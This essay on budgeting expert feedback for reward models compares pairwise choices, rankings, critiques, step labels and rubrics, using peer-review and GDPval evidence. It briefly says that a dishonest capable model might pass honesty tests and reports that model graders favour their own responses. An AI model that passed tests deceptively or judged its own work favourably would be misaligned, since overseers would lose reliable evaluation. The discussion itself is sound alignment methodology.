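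*Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to combine scores and rankings. The method treats a score of 6 as anything between 5.5 and 6.5, and uses the ranking to estimate where in that range the reviewer's opinion falls. If an expert gives reports B and D a 6 but ranks B higher, B might become 6.2 and D 5.8. On review data from ICLR 2017, the method made about 30% fewer ordering errors than the best alternative tested.

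Liu and colleagues' method recovers each reviewer's opinion in finer detail, but it can't correct a wrong opinion. They say ranking should add little time because reviewers spend most of their time reading. They didn't time the ranking, but their claim fits the timing experiment in which marking passages raised the time per pair from 419 to 455 seconds.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

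An expert may misjudge research because they misread a graph, are tired or dislike a particular method. If these errors vary randomly from one expert to the next, adding experts reduces their effect. But adding experts doesn't correct errors that a whole panel may share, such as a preference for fluent reports.

Suppose experts score reports from 1 to 10. Each expert's score contains a shared error b and a personal error with standard deviation s. For the average of k experts, the expected squared error is

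b² + s²/k.

With b = 1 and s = 2, one expert has an expected squared error of 5. Four experts bring it down to 2 and sixteen to 1.25, but adding more can't bring it below 1. Because shared errors don't cause disagreement, agreement statistics can't detect them.

Reviewers do share some biases. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment at the 2017 WSDM conference, where reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who couldn't. Names can be hidden, but it would be much harder to hide how fluent the writing is.

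The two studies by Si and colleagues include a more worrying example. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the 43 proposals that researchers later carried out.

| Source of proposal | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI system | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers expected the AI system's ideas to work better than the experts' ideas. Afterwards, they scored the AI system's ideas lower, although that difference could be due to chance. Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. Random error alone would be unlikely to favour one group of 24 ideas so consistently, so more reviewers of the same kind would probably have made the same mistake with greater confidence.

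Exposing that mistake took about 100 hours of work per idea. For much alignment research, no comparable check exists. For example, nobody can test whether a training method will keep a far more capable model honest until such a model exists, and even then a dishonest model might pass the test. If alignment researchers share a wrong assumption about what honest behaviour looks like, their judgements will agree, and a reward model will learn the assumption from data that look reliable.

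High agreement between AI judges can also mislead. *APRES* (2026) finds that committees of language-model reviewers can be much more consistent than human ones. But Si and colleagues (2024) warn that replacing human reviewers with models may reduce variance while adding bias, because models can consistently rely on the wrong cues.

### Checking a judgement by its reasons

Even random errors don't always average out. A majority vote helps only if each expert is more likely to be right than wrong, which can fail to hold when a flaw is well hidden. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of noticing the reworded test questions in report A, and those who notice prefer report B while the rest prefer A. In a panel of nine, a majority prefers B only about 10% of the time, even though at least one expert notices the flaw about 96% of the time.

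If that expert writes down the reason, the other eight can turn to page 14 and check. With votes alone, they would see only that a colleague disagreed. Beygelzimer and colleagues report similar cases from the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees disagreed because one had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers normally accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, but they rejected four such papers because of a fatal flaw.

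Committees can still disagree after stating their reasons, as they did in two other cases over whether a flaw was fatal. The organisers showed the senior reviewers of split papers the other committee's reviews and asked for their opinion. In 48% of responses, they said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, they still agreed with their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they said the other committee was right. The responses covered 99 of the 203 split papers, and more conscientious reviewers may have been more likely to reply.

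Experts also tend to give different reasons. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares the reviews of papers that two NeurIPS committees both judged in 2021. When a reviewer on one committee made a claim, the other committee made exactly the same claim only one time in eight, and raised the point at any level of detail about one time in three. The committees overlapped on 40% of broad judgements and 31% of specific points.

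A claim that only one committee made may still be right, so methods such as RM-NLHF, which penalise reasons that one expert didn't give, may often penalise valid ones. Combining two experts' critiques would give the model a fuller list to match, but would require a second reading.

The question the second expert is asked also matters. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), people who judged the quality of NeurIPS reviews disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. Asking "Is this a good critique?" therefore runs into the same disagreement. "Do these test questions reword training questions?" is narrower, and the expert can answer it from the report and its data.

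The checker also needs the same version of the report that the reviewer read. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* used a language model, Grok 4.5, to check reviewers' claims against 101 papers. But it checked them against the final public versions, which authors could have revised after the reviews. If a reviewer correctly complained about a missing experiment and the authors then added it, the model could mark the complaint as false.

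### What 100 hours buys

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of expert time and assumes the following:

- reading a report takes 60 minutes
- choosing between two reports takes another 6 minutes
- ranking four reports takes another 24 minutes
- writing critiques of a pair takes 30 minutes, on top of the choice
- labelling the steps of one report takes another 60 minutes
- writing a rubric takes 4 hours, and a language model then does the marking.

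All these times are assumptions. The last column repeats the calculation for texts that take two minutes to read, with every other time unchanged.

| Format | Minutes per item | Items in 100 hours | Items with a two-minute read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 126 | 47 | 600 |
| Ranking of four | 264 | 22 (132 implied pairs) | 187 (1,122 implied pairs) |
| Choice with critiques | 156 | 38 | 150 |
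| Report with step labels | 120 | 50 | 96 |
| Rubric | 240 | 25 | 25 |

With hour-long reports, adding critiques means giving up 9 of 47 pairs. With two-minute texts, it means giving up 450 of 600.

The comparison with step labels changes even more. In the time experts take to label the steps of 50 long reports, they could make 47 choices. With short texts, the same time allows 96 sets of step labels or 600 choices. This part of the table is exaggerated, since nobody would spend an hour labelling an answer that takes two minutes to read. If every time shrank in proportion to the reading time, the formats would compare just as they do for long reports. The comparison depends on how long each format takes relative to reading, and text length affects it only because some of the extra work, such as writing one decisive reason, doesn't grow with the text.

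Ranking yields more pairs than separate choices at both lengths, counting every pair a ranking implies. However, the 132 implied pairs overlap heavily because they come from only 88 reports, while the 47 choices cover 94. The rankings can carry at most about 101 bits and the choices at most 47, so ranking's advantage is at most about 2.1 to 1 in bits, compared with 2.8 to 1 in pairs.

Experts can also rank and critique the same reports, so that they read them only once. Reading four reports, ranking them and writing critiques of two pairs takes an expert 324 minutes. At that rate, 100 hours is enough for 18 rankings and 36 critiqued pairs, compared with 22 rankings or 38 critiqued pairs if all the time goes to one format.

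#### Using measured times

No measured time matches these assumptions exactly, but several come close enough to test them.

| Judgement | Measured time | Number in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a research proposal | 31.7 minutes | 189 |
| Review of a short paper and its code | 52.5 minutes | 114 |
| First comparison on a GDPval task, with reasons | 109 minutes | 55 |
| All errors marked in an AI agent's log, first pass | 30 to 40 minutes | 150 to 200 |
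| The same log after four rounds of checking | Almost 2 hours | About 50 |
| Rubric for a web research task | 28 hours | 3 |

The GDPval time supports the assumption of 156 minutes for critiqued pairs, which is longer but of the same order. The log times, from the TRAIL dataset, suggest that two hours is reasonable for a report with carefully checked step labels.

The estimate of 25 rubrics in 100 hours looks far too optimistic. The project by Sharma and colleagues took 28 hours per rubric, which would produce only 3 in that time, although the 28 hours may include time spent marking reports. Editing a language model's draft might bring the time closer to four hours per rubric, but nobody has measured this for alignment research.

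Reading time is also uncertain. At three hours per 30-page report, experts could compare 16 pairs in 100 hours if they only chose the better report, or 15 if they also wrote critiques.

### Changing the noise

About 39 of the 47 choices would be right if experts were as reliable as the GDPval agreement suggests, and about 35 if they were as reliable as the conference reviewers, but the developer wouldn't know which were wrong.

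Having three experts judge each pair would raise accuracy from 73% to about 83%, but the budget would cover only 15 pairs. The earlier formula for noisy choices gives about 5 bits in total for those 15 majority votes, compared with about 8 for 47 single choices. Spreading the experts over more reports is therefore better for training if their errors are independent and the reward model can tolerate wrong labels.

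Checking an expert's reasons takes less time than repeating the whole judgement. If a second expert can check the decisive reason in 10 minutes, the developer gets 36 critiqued and checked pairs, compared with 23 if two experts judge every pair from scratch. However, the quick check won't find a flaw that the first expert missed.

The format might also change how often experts are right. Writing reasons could make them read more carefully. A rise in accuracy from 73% to about 76% would be enough for the verdicts in 38 critiqued pairs to carry as much information as 47 plain choices, even if the developer discarded the critiques. Ranking could make experts less accurate, if someone who has read four long reports starts to confuse them.

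### Reusing reports already read

The figure of 47 choices assumes the expert reads two new reports for each choice. If the developer has many reports for the same task, and the expert remembers them, the expert can compare each new report with one they have already read. The expert then reads 91 reports and makes 90 choices instead of 47. If each report appears in four comparisons, the expert can read 83 reports and make 166 choices.

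GDPval provides some evidence that familiarity saves time. The 109 minutes apply only to an expert's first comparison on a task, and later ones should be faster because the expert already knows the request and the reference files.

Reusing reports strengthens the case for choices over critiques. If the expert has already read one of the two reports in each comparison, the budget covers 90 choices or 61 critiqued pairs. Critiques then reduce the number of pairs by about a third, instead of a fifth when both reports are new, because with less reading to do, the expert spends a larger share of the time giving feedback. In practice the difference would be smaller, because an expert who has already critiqued a report needn't explain the same points again.

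The extra choices are worth less than the same number of independent choices, though, because one missed flaw can affect all four of a report's comparisons. A reward model may also learn less about other research from 166 choices about one honesty experiment than from 47 choices spread over many tasks.

### How well a model applies a rubric

The value of 25 rubrics depends on the model that applies them. In the earlier rubric for the honesty experiment, report A scored 0.31 and report B scored 0.92. If the model fails to detect the reworded test questions, A's score rises to 0.69, which is still below B's. If it also fails to detect that A's conclusion is too strong, A's score rises to 1.00 and passes B's.

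If the model missed each flaw 10% of the time and the two errors were independent, A would win about 1% of the time. But the errors would tend to occur together, because there is little wrong with the conclusion if the test questions are taken to be new, so A could win close to 10% of the time. If the model missed each flaw half the time, A could win between 25% and 50% of markings.

Evidence on overall judgements suggests that such errors are common. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval matched human experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between experts. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. Neither figure measures how well a current top model would apply a specific criterion to a research report. OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader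 also agreed with experts less often when judging work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own responses, which could affect every report a model marks.

The developer can use some of the 100 hours to check the rubrics. If the expert also reads one report for each rubric and then spends 10 minutes marking it by hand, each rubric takes 5 hours 10 minutes, and the budget covers 19 rubrics instead of 25. Marking one report per rubric can expose a badly worded criterion, but it isn't enough to measure how often the model makes a rare mistake.

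### Why the counts don't give a winner

Choices, rankings and rubrics are different kinds of feedback, so 50 of one aren't necessarily better than 22 of another. From the budget, we can only calculate how much each ranking or rubric would have to improve the reward model to match the choices. If accuracy rose in proportion to the number of items, the break-even points would be as follows.

| Format | Gain needed per item, hour-long reports | Gain needed per item, two-minute texts |
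|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 1 | 1 |
| Choice with critiques | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Ranking of four | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Report with step labels | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Rubric | 1.9 | 24 |

For long reports, a critiqued pair has to provide only about 1.2 times as much training signal as a plain choice to justify the extra expert time. That seems easy, but nobody has measured the gain from critiques with research reports and this few labels. The gain could even be negative, as it was when NVIDIA trained a reward model to write annotators' justifications.

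Gains aren't proportional to the number of items either. A model might learn very little from the first few step labels and a great deal from the next thousand, or the first ten rubrics might cover most of what the other fifteen contain. So the best format for 100 hours may not be the best for 1,000.

Measuring the gain would take more expert time than the 100-hour budget. A developer would have to train a reward model on each format and test it on new reports that experts had compared. Comparing 100 test pairs at 126 minutes each would take 210 hours. If the experts were right 82% of the time, improving the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 75% would raise its agreement with them from about 63% to 66%. With 100 pairs, each agreement figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test would probably miss the improvement.
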